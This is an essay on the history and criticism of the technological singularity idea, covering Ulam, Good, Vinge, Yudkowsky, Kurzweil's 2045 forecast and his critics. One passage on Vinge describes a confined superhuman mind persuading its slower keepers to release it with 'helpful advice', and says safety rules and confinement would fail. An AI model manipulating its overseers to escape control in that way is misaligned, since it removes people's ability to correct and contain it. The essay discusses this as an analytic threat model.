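# The technological singularity: how the idea has been told, criticised and received

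## What the technological singularity is and who first described it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period when greater-than-human intelligence drives change that humans cannot predict or control. In most versions of the idea, this intelligence belongs to machines, though in some it belongs to people whose brains technology has improved. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its name and most of its present form in two short pieces published in 1983 and 1993. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous with a 2005 book in which he put the date at about 2045, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned part of it into a formal argument. Some supporters look forward to the event, while others dread it. Critics have mostly doubted that it will happen, and many have explained the belief as a substitute religion or a sales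 pitch.

### What counts as a singularity

Supporters of the singularity describe it in different ways. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who began organising conference sessions on the subject in 2009, found that the accounts he read differed over whether it would be an event or a period, whether similar ones had already occurred, and whether the new intelligence would be artificial or human. This made it unclear what critics were attacking. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) identified three components that he thought every careful account shared: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

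Acceleration means growth that speeds up over time. Authors apply the term to different things, such as intelligence itself, the computing power that a dollar buys, or the output of the whole economy. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history after which the old ways of understanding it stop working. Eden says this could take anywhere from a few hours to several decades. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which nobody outside can see what happens. Superintelligence is intelligence so far above the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task that an IQ score for it would be meaningless.

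Superintelligence was a late addition to the definition of the singularity. When Eden, Moor and colleagues collected essays by believers and sceptics in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), they treated acceleration and discontinuity as sufficient. Eden explained in a footnote four years later that they had taken superintelligence as implied. Making this requirement explicit changes who belongs in the history. A historian who expects coal and electricity to carry society over a threshold has a theory of the singularity under the older definition but not under the newer one. The philosophical critique *Against the singularity hypothesis* still follows the 2012 definition, and requires only a quantity, accelerated growth in it, and a resulting break in human history.

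Eden also separates two scenarios that are both called the singularity. In the first, which writers usually describe as a danger, software reaches and then surpasses the human level. The second, usually called intelligence amplification (IA), has people merging with their technology, becoming superintelligent and overcoming disease and ageing. Writers usually present it as a triumph. Eden reasonably blames the shared name for a good deal of confusion in the press, since it can mean either human extinction or a cure for ageing.

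### The founding texts

The earliest text usually cited is an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who did founding work on game theory and computers and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls his friend's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and turn to other things. He then describes, in a single sentence, a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Ulam writes that these together seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

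Ulam says nothing more about the singularity, and he mentions no thinking machines, date or mechanism. He puts von Neumann's preceding remark about science in quotation marks but not this one, and strictly speaking he does not say which of the two men brought up the singularity. Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) exchanged letters about the draft. Ulam described it as "written in haste", but Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the institute where von Neumann had worked, liked it so much that he would not change a word. The sentence about the singularity is the same in the draft and in print.

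We can only guess what the phrase meant, but "essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. It is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that no value, finite or infinite, can sensibly be assigned to the function there. The standard example is e^(1/z) at zero, which grows without limit as z approaches zero from the positive side but shrinks to zero as z approaches from the negative side. On the following page, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics from his knowledge of history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the procedure for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. The phrase may well have meant a point at which extending the course of history in this way fails. Eden thinks the word "singularity" comes from black holes rather than from mathematics, but that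 cannot be right for a sentence of 1957, since physicists adopted the name "black hole" only in the 1960s.

It is unclear whether von Neumann had anything hopeful in mind. Ulam reports that von Neumann's forecasts before and during the Second World War were mostly very good, but that after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely, almost at once. His remark about human affairs being unable to continue could have come from that fear as easily as from any expectation about computers.

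Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes, brought machines into the idea. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It would leave people far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention they ever needed to make. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

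Good attached a condition to his remark about the last invention, which holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not show in that passage that the machine would be docile, or how anyone might make it so. The condition is strange because it makes the controllers depend on the machine for instructions on how to control it. Good still wanted the machine built soon, and he opens the paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

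Very little of Good's paper is about the intelligence explosion. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of its 58 pages. Most of the rest sets out a theory of how groups of brain cells store memories and meanings, which Good thought a designer would need. His argument for the explosion is short. He says it would "unquestionably" follow once a machine can design a better one, but he gives no reason to expect each step to be as large or as quick as the last. Without something like that, machines would improve but there would be no explosion.

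Vinge published his first version of the idea in January 1983, in a column on page 10 of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. He argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, they will bring about a transition as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The one-page column had room for little more than this image. Vinge made the full case ten years later, at a symposium in March 1993 that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor.

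In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He described four routes. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks and their users might wake up as a single entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users could fairly be called superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Having several routes made him more confident in his prediction, but by his own account all except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, so they are less independent than they appear.

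Vinge based his dates on hardware too, by extending the steady curve that computing power had followed for decades. A friend had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been promising results in thirty years for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. Machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever wake up. He knew it was uncertain when hardware would match the brain. At a workshop in 1992, most participants put this ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people usually suppose, in which case the machines of the day might fall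 short by a factor of ten billion.

Vinge explains why the change would be so abrupt by comparing it with the arrival of human beings. Animals adapt, but mostly no faster than natural selection, which has to try things out in the world. People can ask "what if" and test the answer in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speed would surpass us as we surpass the animals. Vinge admits that he can offer only analogy for the period just after the event.

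Vinge argues that competition makes the singularity impossible to stop. Every advance in automation brings an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so compelling that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He thinks this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. His claim is conditional (if the singularity can happen, it will), so it doesn't show that superhuman intelligence is possible. It also assumes that each party thinks the advantage outweighs the danger or expects the others to go ahead regardless, which Vinge asserts more than he argues.

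Vinge returns to competition in his reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who hoped to use superhuman devices safely by locking them up or binding them with rules. Vinge says that rules strict enough to be safe would make a device less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and that people would build the rivals. He also doubts that locking a device up would work. He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to release. Vinge calls an ordinary mind that has been speeded up weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind. He suspects that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would still not arrive at any human insight.

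Vinge also draws on his own trade, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology will do, and he says more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led to something unknowable in the near future. Anyone who writes a character cleverer than every human being meets the same difficulty on a small scale. This is weak evidence about the future, since the difficulty may only show the limits of novelists. But it explains why unpredictability matters so much more to Vinge than it did to Good.

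Vinge writes that he had hoped intelligence amplification would be the safer path, but he was not convinced. His view therefore does not fit Eden's division of the scenarios into a frightening one about machines and a cheerful one about people. One reader of his draft had remarked that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person, because humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

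### Three claims under one name

"Singularity" had come to mean so many things that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, tried to separate the meanings in a blog post for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He identified three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

The core claim of Accelerating Change, Kurzweil's school, is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, from which one can predict when particular inventions will arrive. The core claim of Event Horizon, Vinge's school, is that human brains produced everything in human history so far, and that a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable,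 because knowing what a greater mind would do requires being as clever as it is.

Yudkowsky places himself and Good in the third school, Intelligence Explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led on average to only 0.9 others, a single improvement would produce about ten in total, including itself, and the process would die out. At 1.1, the total would grow without limit, with more than a hundred new improvements in the fiftieth round alone. So one can accept that machines will improve their successors and still deny the explosion, because the disagreement is over this average, which nobody had measured by 2007.

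The core claims support one another, but the strong ones do not. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to describe the world of 2099. If machines overtake people before then, the forecast contradicts the strong form of Event Horizon, because it predicts what minds beyond human understanding will have done. It also contradicts the strong form of Intelligence Explosion, because the two-year doubling reflects the pace of human engineers, and there is no reason for it to last once much faster minds do the engineering.

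This is a good objection to anyone who extends a single curve through the singularity and beyond, but not to every mixture of the schools. Vinge used a hardware trend to date the event, a runaway to explain its speed, and the opaque wall to describe what comes afterwards. These fit together well enough because he mostly stopped extrapolating at the wall. However, the last part of his 1993 paper discusses at some length minds that copy themselves, merge, and talk to each other at enormous bandwidth, which is inconsistent with a strict belief in the wall.

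Yudkowsky had a motive for separating the schools, since this distinguished his own from Kurzweil's charts. He also sensibly required a school to offer premises and a conclusion. An older definition, used by a group of technological optimists called Extropians, made the singularity the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky objects that although one can define such a moment, nothing follows from it.

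### A lineage put together afterwards

Histories of the idea usually present it as passing from von Neumann to Good to Vinge, a sequence that Vinge himself put together. His 1993 paper quotes Ulam's sentence about von Neumann, then Good's paragraph, and finds something missing in both. Vinge thinks von Neumann was still talking about "normal progress", whereas he considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Good, in his view, understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argues that such a machine would not be a tool of humans, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

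Later writers tended to repeat the attributions and drop the reservations. Ulam had described a conversation with von Neumann, but Vinge wrote that Ulam had "paraphrased" him. In their 2012 introduction, Eden and colleagues wrote that von Neumann "is quoted as saying" the sentence. By 2016 Eden was writing that von Neumann "forecasted" the singularity and calling the sentence his "canonical definition", although it doesn't mention superintelligence, which Eden had just made part of the definition. Yudkowsky instead credited Vinge with coining the word, which Vinge had not claimed to have done.

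Good's argument did not depend on von Neumann's remark, and the word singularity does not occur in the passage usually quoted from his paper. According to Good's own note, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, finds the mechanism already in something Good wrote in 1959. Turing, Good's wartime colleague, also appears in the timeline and is a likelier source for the idea than von Neumann. He said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. Turing in turn referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a people who have given up advanced machinery for fear of what it would evolve into.

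The usual account leaves out other forerunners. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, argued that better knowledge would improve education, that better education would produce more knowledge, and that people might in time improve their own faculties. Mahendra Prasad, writing in *AI Magazine*, credits him with the first hypothesis of an intelligence explosion and the first mathematical model of one. If Prasad is right, the earliest version of the idea was about people rather than machines. Machines that design better machines had appeared in American magazine fiction by 1932, in John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution". Eden and colleagues point out that G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer, used trend curves in *Analog* in 1961 to predict a great disruption early in the twenty-first century. Vinge published a story in the same magazine five years later, and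 he cited Stine in 1993, but for an article about extraterrestrials.

The most striking omission is the American historian Henry Adams. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he used coal to measure progress. World output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and over the same period engineers had learned to get three or four times more power from each ton. He checked the ten-year doubling against ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic. Halving that figure for every ten years back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. He expected that, if the rate held, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and would be "a sort of God" beside any earlier creature. Another generation of this acceleration, he wrote, would require "a new social mind".

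Adams put dates to this five years later, in an essay that his brother Brooks published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Coal suggested to Adams that social change accelerates by a law of squares, and he applied that law to whole phases of history. He gave the Religious Phase a value of 36 and the Mechanical Phase, from 1600 to 1900, a value of 36 squared, or 1,296. The twentieth century would have the square of that, nearly 1.7 million, which he called "equivalent to a straight line to infinity". He did not, as is usually said, extend the coal figures to infinity and arrive at 2025.

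Adams calculated the length of each phase by applying the rule in reverse, taking the square root of the length of the one before. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, so the Electric Phase would last about seventeen and a half and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. As a fallback, he supposed that the Mechanical Phase might last another century, until 2000. The next two phases would then last 20 years and about four and a half, which gives 2025. Eden and colleagues, who think Adams was probably the first writer to describe a technological singularity, rightly call the 2025 date remarkably close to modern forecasts, but they don't mention that his first choice was 1921.

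The arithmetic also depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so a historian who counted in months would have the Electric Phase last five years and end by 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. Nor does the rule produce an end point, so the end of history in 1921 was Adams's choice. Repeated square roots of a number of years greater than one approach one year but never reach it, so the phases could go on forever.

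Adams admitted that he did not know what would come next. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, as John Stuart Mill had expected, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change "of the worm to the butterfly". His account included an accelerating quantity and a break in history, which are all that the 2012 definition requires, but it did not involve thinking machines. The closest he came to superintelligence was the new American of the year 2000, who would deal with complexities that no earlier mind could imagine and would find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth.

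## The singularity as a law of history: Kurzweil's case and its technical critics

Ray Kurzweil proposed a law of acceleration similar to Henry Adams's, but he based it on the price of computing, for which he had much better figures than Adams had for coal. He claims that technology has sped up so regularly for so long that extending the curve gives a date for the singularity. In its critical account, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) presents this as a supposed proof that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". Kurzweil does sometimes write that way, and he calls the singularity a destiny, but some parts of his case are much stronger than others.

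### From Moore's law to a law of evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the basic argument first. In *Mind Children* (1988) he plotted how much computing a dollar had bought since 1900, estimated the computing power of the brain by scaling up from the retina, and extended the trend until it reached that estimate. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a personal computer to do so by 2030. Kurzweil came to a similar view at about the same time in his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, and spent the next decade collecting data.

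Strictly, Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, which date from about 1958. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy on each, adjusted for inflation. The growth continued through five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, it also sped up, with the doubling time falling from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

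This is his best evidence. An IBM research head had suggested that Moore's law was only a set of goals that the chip industry set itself and then worked to meet. That may be true, but it can't explain the half-century of growth before the industry existed.

Kurzweil attributes accelerating progress to two feedback loops. Engineers use each generation of technology to design the next, so progress makes further progress easier. Success also attracts money. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, but by 2005 it took in more than a trillion dollars a year, and many more people were therefore working on the next improvement. Kurzweil thinks this second loop makes the growth rate itself increase. He calls the whole pattern the law of accelerating returns and applies it to biological evolution as well as technology.

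Kurzweil claims that exponential growth comes from a succession of technologies, not from any single one. Progress with one method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off when engineers have exhausted the method. By then another method is ready to take over. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, stress this distinction between a single technology and the "cascade of S-curves". The cascade can grow exponentially even though none of its individual curves is exponential. If a new technology takes over every ten years, and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last, performance rises about tenfold per decade for as long as the replacements keep coming.

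The argument depends heavily on that last condition. The replacements have to arrive on time and raise the limit by about the same factor, and the feedback argument guarantees neither. Kurzweil can point to five successive computing technologies. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, extends the law to the history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs. In the first four, information is stored in atoms, then in DNA, then in brains, then in technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its machines, and this merger is the singularity. In the sixth, this intelligence spreads outwards until it has made the matter of the universe capable of computation. Each epoch uses the methods of the one before and takes far less time. On his chart,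 the first complex cells appear two billion years after the origin of life, and the World Wide Web appears fourteen years after the personal computer.

Kurzweil expects the singularity to leave people vastly more intelligent and able to live as long as they want. He argues that change won't have to slow down once people can no longer keep up with it, because by then machines, not ordinary people, will set the pace by redesigning themselves in a cycle that no unaided mind can follow.

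Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress now doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His figure can be roughly reproduced by adding ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, which gives 20,460. This sum applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, and smooth growth gives about 14,800. A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress", unlike instructions per second, so the doubling per decade depends on someone's judgement of which inventions count.

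### The arithmetic behind 2045

Kurzweil derives the date of the singularity from the hardware trend. He writes that he "set the date" at 2045, and he had to choose one because a smooth curve has no natural break. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation step by step. Kurzweil allows 10^16 calculations per second for one human brain, the top of his range of estimates, so ten billion brains would perform 10^26. He compares this total with the computing power the world will buy in a single year.

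| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| New computing power each year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Ratio to all human brains (10^26) | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

The main attraction of Kurzweil's calculation is that large errors have little effect on the predicted date. If a brain needs a thousand times more computing than he thought, machines catch up ten doublings later, which is only ten years at one doubling a year.

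The second column is harder to defend than the first. Getting from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allows about thirteen years for them, which requires an average doubling time of about five months. In 2005 he put the doubling time at about a year. At that rate, the world would reach 10^26 in the early 2060s. The date of 2045 therefore depends on the growth rate continuing to rise, which is the most speculative part of the law.

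Kurzweil expects that in the early 2030s people will already add as much computing power each year as all human brains contain. He says this will not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough to count as a singularity. AI Impacts makes the more basic objection that he gives no reason why the singularity should require a billion times as much. It suggests that the billionfold figure makes some sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. It also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's output with a total stock of brains, though this hardly matters if computers last only a few years.

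Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for machines to think, and in 2005 he expected the software to come from studying the brain. Because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and researchers were quickly turning the scans into working models of brain regions, he expected good models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts points out that he shows this work is fast but not that it will be fast enough, since he never measures it in the same terms as the hardware.

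### Why an exponential never reaches infinity

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size, or dx/dt = kx. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting amount, and the doubling time is constant. x has a finite value on every date, however large k is. The same is true of the "double exponential" growth that Kurzweil sees in computing.

In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the size, dx/dt = kx². The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), where T = 1/(kx₀) and x₀ is the initial size. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. At that point, T, the quantity has no finite value.

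A literal singularity needs hyperbolic growth, or some other growth that outruns every exponential in a finite time, and growth under Kurzweil's law doesn't do this. Kurzweil acknowledged this in 2005, writing that growth would stay finite but become so steep that it would seem to break the continuity of history. He made the same point to the blogger Kevin Drum, who added the reply to Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). Confusingly, when Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" in his book, he draws the curve of 1/x, which is a hyperbola.

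Feedback alone does not determine what kind of growth to expect. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, gives the example of computer chess, where exponential improvements in the inputs to programs produced only linear gains in playing strength. If designing better machines is similar, and a machine's rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of its intelligence, then intelligence will grow only slightly faster than linearly. Machines would keep improving their successors, but without the explosion that Good predicted.

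Pedersen's partly playful *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* shows how easily curve fitting can produce a date for the singularity. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five series of data about AI and got a date, but a straight line fitted four of the series better. The date came entirely from the fifth, which drew on research papers.

Exponential growth also has no "knee", the bend at which a curve seems to turn upwards. Multiplying an exponential by a constant is the same as shifting it in time, so changing the graph's vertical scale moves the apparent bend. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was just beginning to reach the knee. In 2024 he wrote that we had entered the sharply steepening part of the curve in the early 2020s.

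Kurzweil gives a reasonable defence in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but says that its effects differ along the curve. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape, but the world changed. On this account, the knee depends on the size of the quantity compared with something else, such as the number of people who might go online, rather than on the shape of the curve. A forecaster has to argue for that comparison separately.

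### Modis and the ceiling

Kurzweil likes to illustrate exponential growth with lily pads that double in number every few days. While they cover less than one per cent of a lake, its owner thinks it safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings later they cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. The story is a good warning about exponential growth, but the growth in it also stops. Once the pads cover one per cent of the lake, they can increase only a hundredfold before they fill it.

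Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, objects to the whole theory because, he argues, nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for ever. Real growth, he says, is logistic: dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), where x is the growing quantity and L is its ceiling. When x is one per cent of L, the growth rate is still 99 per cent of what it would be without a ceiling, and at ten per cent of L it is still 90 per cent. An analyst with slightly noisy data could not tell the two curves apart until the quantity was a fair way towards its ceiling. Modis thinks the point Kurzweil calls the knee comes at about one per cent of the ceiling, which would leave room for only a hundredfold increase.

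Kurzweil's cascade answers this for any single technology, but Modis applies the logistic curve to the cascade as well. Kurzweil then has to fall back on physics. He accepts that there is a ceiling, but says the law will hold until intelligence has nearly saturated the matter and energy in our part of the universe. If he is right, the limit is far beyond what the singularity requires. But physical possibility does not show that engineers will find the succession of technologies needed to get there, or how quickly.

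Neither man can locate the ceiling from the curve. Modis's factor of a hundred assumes that the knee is a real point on the curve, which is the same mistake he is correcting. Others have been bad at predicting when a trend will level off, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two examples. The *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report, repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power was about to flatten, but it kept growing. In early 2026 a team from Wharton, the American business school, fitted curves to a well-known graph of AI capabilities and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released was well above their line. All exponentials end, but knowing this is very little help in forecasting the next few years. Nor is a trend's failure to flatten so far more than weak support for a predicted date forty years away.

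### The milestone chart

The most famous picture in Kurzweil's 2005 book is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an important event happened, such as the appearance of the first mammals or the invention of printing. The vertical axis shows the number of years from that event to the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down from the origin of life to the personal computer.

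PZ Myers, an American biologist, objected that Kurzweil had picked milestones that would fall on the line. Kurzweil treats the telephone, electricity and radio as one event, and writing and the wheel as another, and each such choice changes the intervals between milestones. Many of his biological milestones are the origins of groups that include humans: mammals, primates, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens*. Each group is part of the one before it, so it has to be younger. A biologist who traced a beetle's ancestry in the same way would also get a list of milestones that moved closer to the present.

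Kurzweil had anticipated the charge that he picked events to fit the trend. His book includes a second chart with fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Together, the events form a thicker band with the same slope as the first chart. Modis grouped them into 28 "canonical milestones", which also follow the line, although his own curve-fitting led him to the opposite conclusion about the future.

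The fifteen lists are good evidence that Kurzweil didn't rig the list himself, though two of them are Modis's own. But they do little to rule out a bias shared by all the compilers, who were modern human beings, several of them writing about human origins. People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so the lists may all give too much weight to recent events.

Kevin Drum, a sympathetic reader who already believed that intelligent machines were coming, found another problem. The chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. When he extended the line to the summer of 2005, it implied that inventions as important as the computer should be arriving about a week apart, which was not happening.

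In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, took this further, arguing that a chart of this kind will point to the present whenever anyone draws it. An invented example shows how this can happen. In a certain country, one equally important event happens every year, so nothing ever accelerates. A chronicler in 2000 lists events from one, ten, a hundred and a thousand years ago, just as another chronicler did in 1500. On each list, events appear to speed up towards the year in which it was written.

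| Date on the list made in 2000 | Date on the list made in 1500 | Years before the list | Years to the next event listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 500 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1400 | 100 | 90 |
| 1990 | 1490 | 10 | 9 |
| 1999 | 1499 | 1 | (none yet) |

Both chroniclers get the same chart. The gap between each event and the next is always nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, so the points fall exactly on a straight line on logarithmic scales, and the gap shrinks to nothing at the chronicler's own present. Although the pace of events in the country never changed, one chronicler would conclude that the singularity was due in 2000 and the other that it was due in 1500.

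Kelly goes too far, however, when he says that Benjamin Franklin would have found the singularity due in 1800 if he had drawn the same graph then. This is true if Franklin made his own list with the usual bias, but not if history really was speeding up towards a fixed date. Suppose that events happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years before 2000. In 2000 each gap is half the age of the event that opens it, and the line is straight. In 1800 the first five events are 7,800, 3,800, 1,800, 800 and 300 years old, but the gaps after them are still 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years. The last gap is more than four-fifths of the age of the event that opens it, so the points bend away from the line. If Franklin had plotted the gaps against ordinary dates, he would have seen them shrinking towards zero in 2000. Milestone lists from earlier centuries could test for the difference,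 since only a real acceleration of this kind would give the same date whenever the list was made.

Kurzweil concedes most of this criticism in his reply. He told both Drum and Kelly that nobody may extend a line on this kind of chart, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot run into the future. One has to plot the data against ordinary dates first. He says the chart is meant only to show that change has accelerated in the past, which fits poorly with calling it a countdown. As the two chroniclers show, the chart cannot establish even past acceleration without some check on how people chose the events. Kurzweil has better evidence in another chart, which covers little more than a century but uses ordinary dates. It shows each new communication technology, from the telephone to the mobile phone, reaching mass use faster than the last.

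None of this rules out a sudden change. When Kelly reposted his essay in early 2026, a reader objected that a phase transition, such as water freezing, does not depend on how fast anything is moving. The temperature falls smoothly, but the structure changes all at once. Kelly appears to have replied, agreeing and conceding that such a change could come any day. If they are right, charts of rates are the wrong evidence for either confirming or dismissing a singularity.

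### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011), Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves dispute the step from hardware to minds rather than the charts. They accept that a singularity might happen one day but think it is very far off. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Researchers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves consider none of these likely by 2045.

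Most of the debate was about the first. Allen and Greaves say that science runs into a "complexity brake". As researchers look more closely at the brain, they find more variation, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). If each discovery takes more effort than the last, exponentially better scanners may yield only steady progress in understanding, similar to the chess result.

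In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) first complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. The complaint had some merit, because the book discusses this subject at length. His main argument was one he had already used against Kelly. The genome contains the design of the brain, and without its repetition it comes to only 30 to 100 million bytes, about the size of a large computer program. He concluded that most of the complexity visible under a microscope must come from simple rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly.

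This limits how much information the design contains, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to discover, since a short program can behave in ways that are extremely hard to work out. The genome also needs a living cell to read it and a body to develop in, and the byte count includes neither.

Kurzweil also accused his critics of "scientist's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulty of its current problem. He recalls that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. Biologists had the sequence by 2003. But sequencing a genome means collecting data, and the neuroscientist David Linden replied that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight. Biologists are still working out what much of the genome does.

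Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that the demand for understanding was mistaken, because a good enough scan would let people simulate a brain without knowing how it works. This is the second of Allen and Greaves's three routes. It needs scanners that capture everything relevant, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows what is relevant.

In the end AI advanced mainly by the third route. Engineers trained large artificial neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain but draw very little on detailed knowledge of it. Allen and Greaves may well have been right that neuroscience would be slow, but progress in AI did not depend on it as they had supposed. Kurzweil made the same mistake, since he had expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

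### What changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the six epochs and both of his main dates, 2029 for a machine that can pass as human in conversation and 2045 for the singularity. He also keeps the law of accelerating returns but states it more narrowly, which makes it much easier to defend. In 2005 the law covered evolution and technology in general. In the new book's introduction it covers information technologies, which he says get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

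Kurzweil's account of software has also changed. He now gives the credit to many-layered neural networks, which became practical once computing was cheap enough and there was enough data to train them. He considers it an advantage that they can solve problems "without understanding them". He still compares them with the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, but he no longer thinks the machines must wait for a complete science of the brain. His forecast still depends on such a science for the merger, in which he expects people to connect their brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud.

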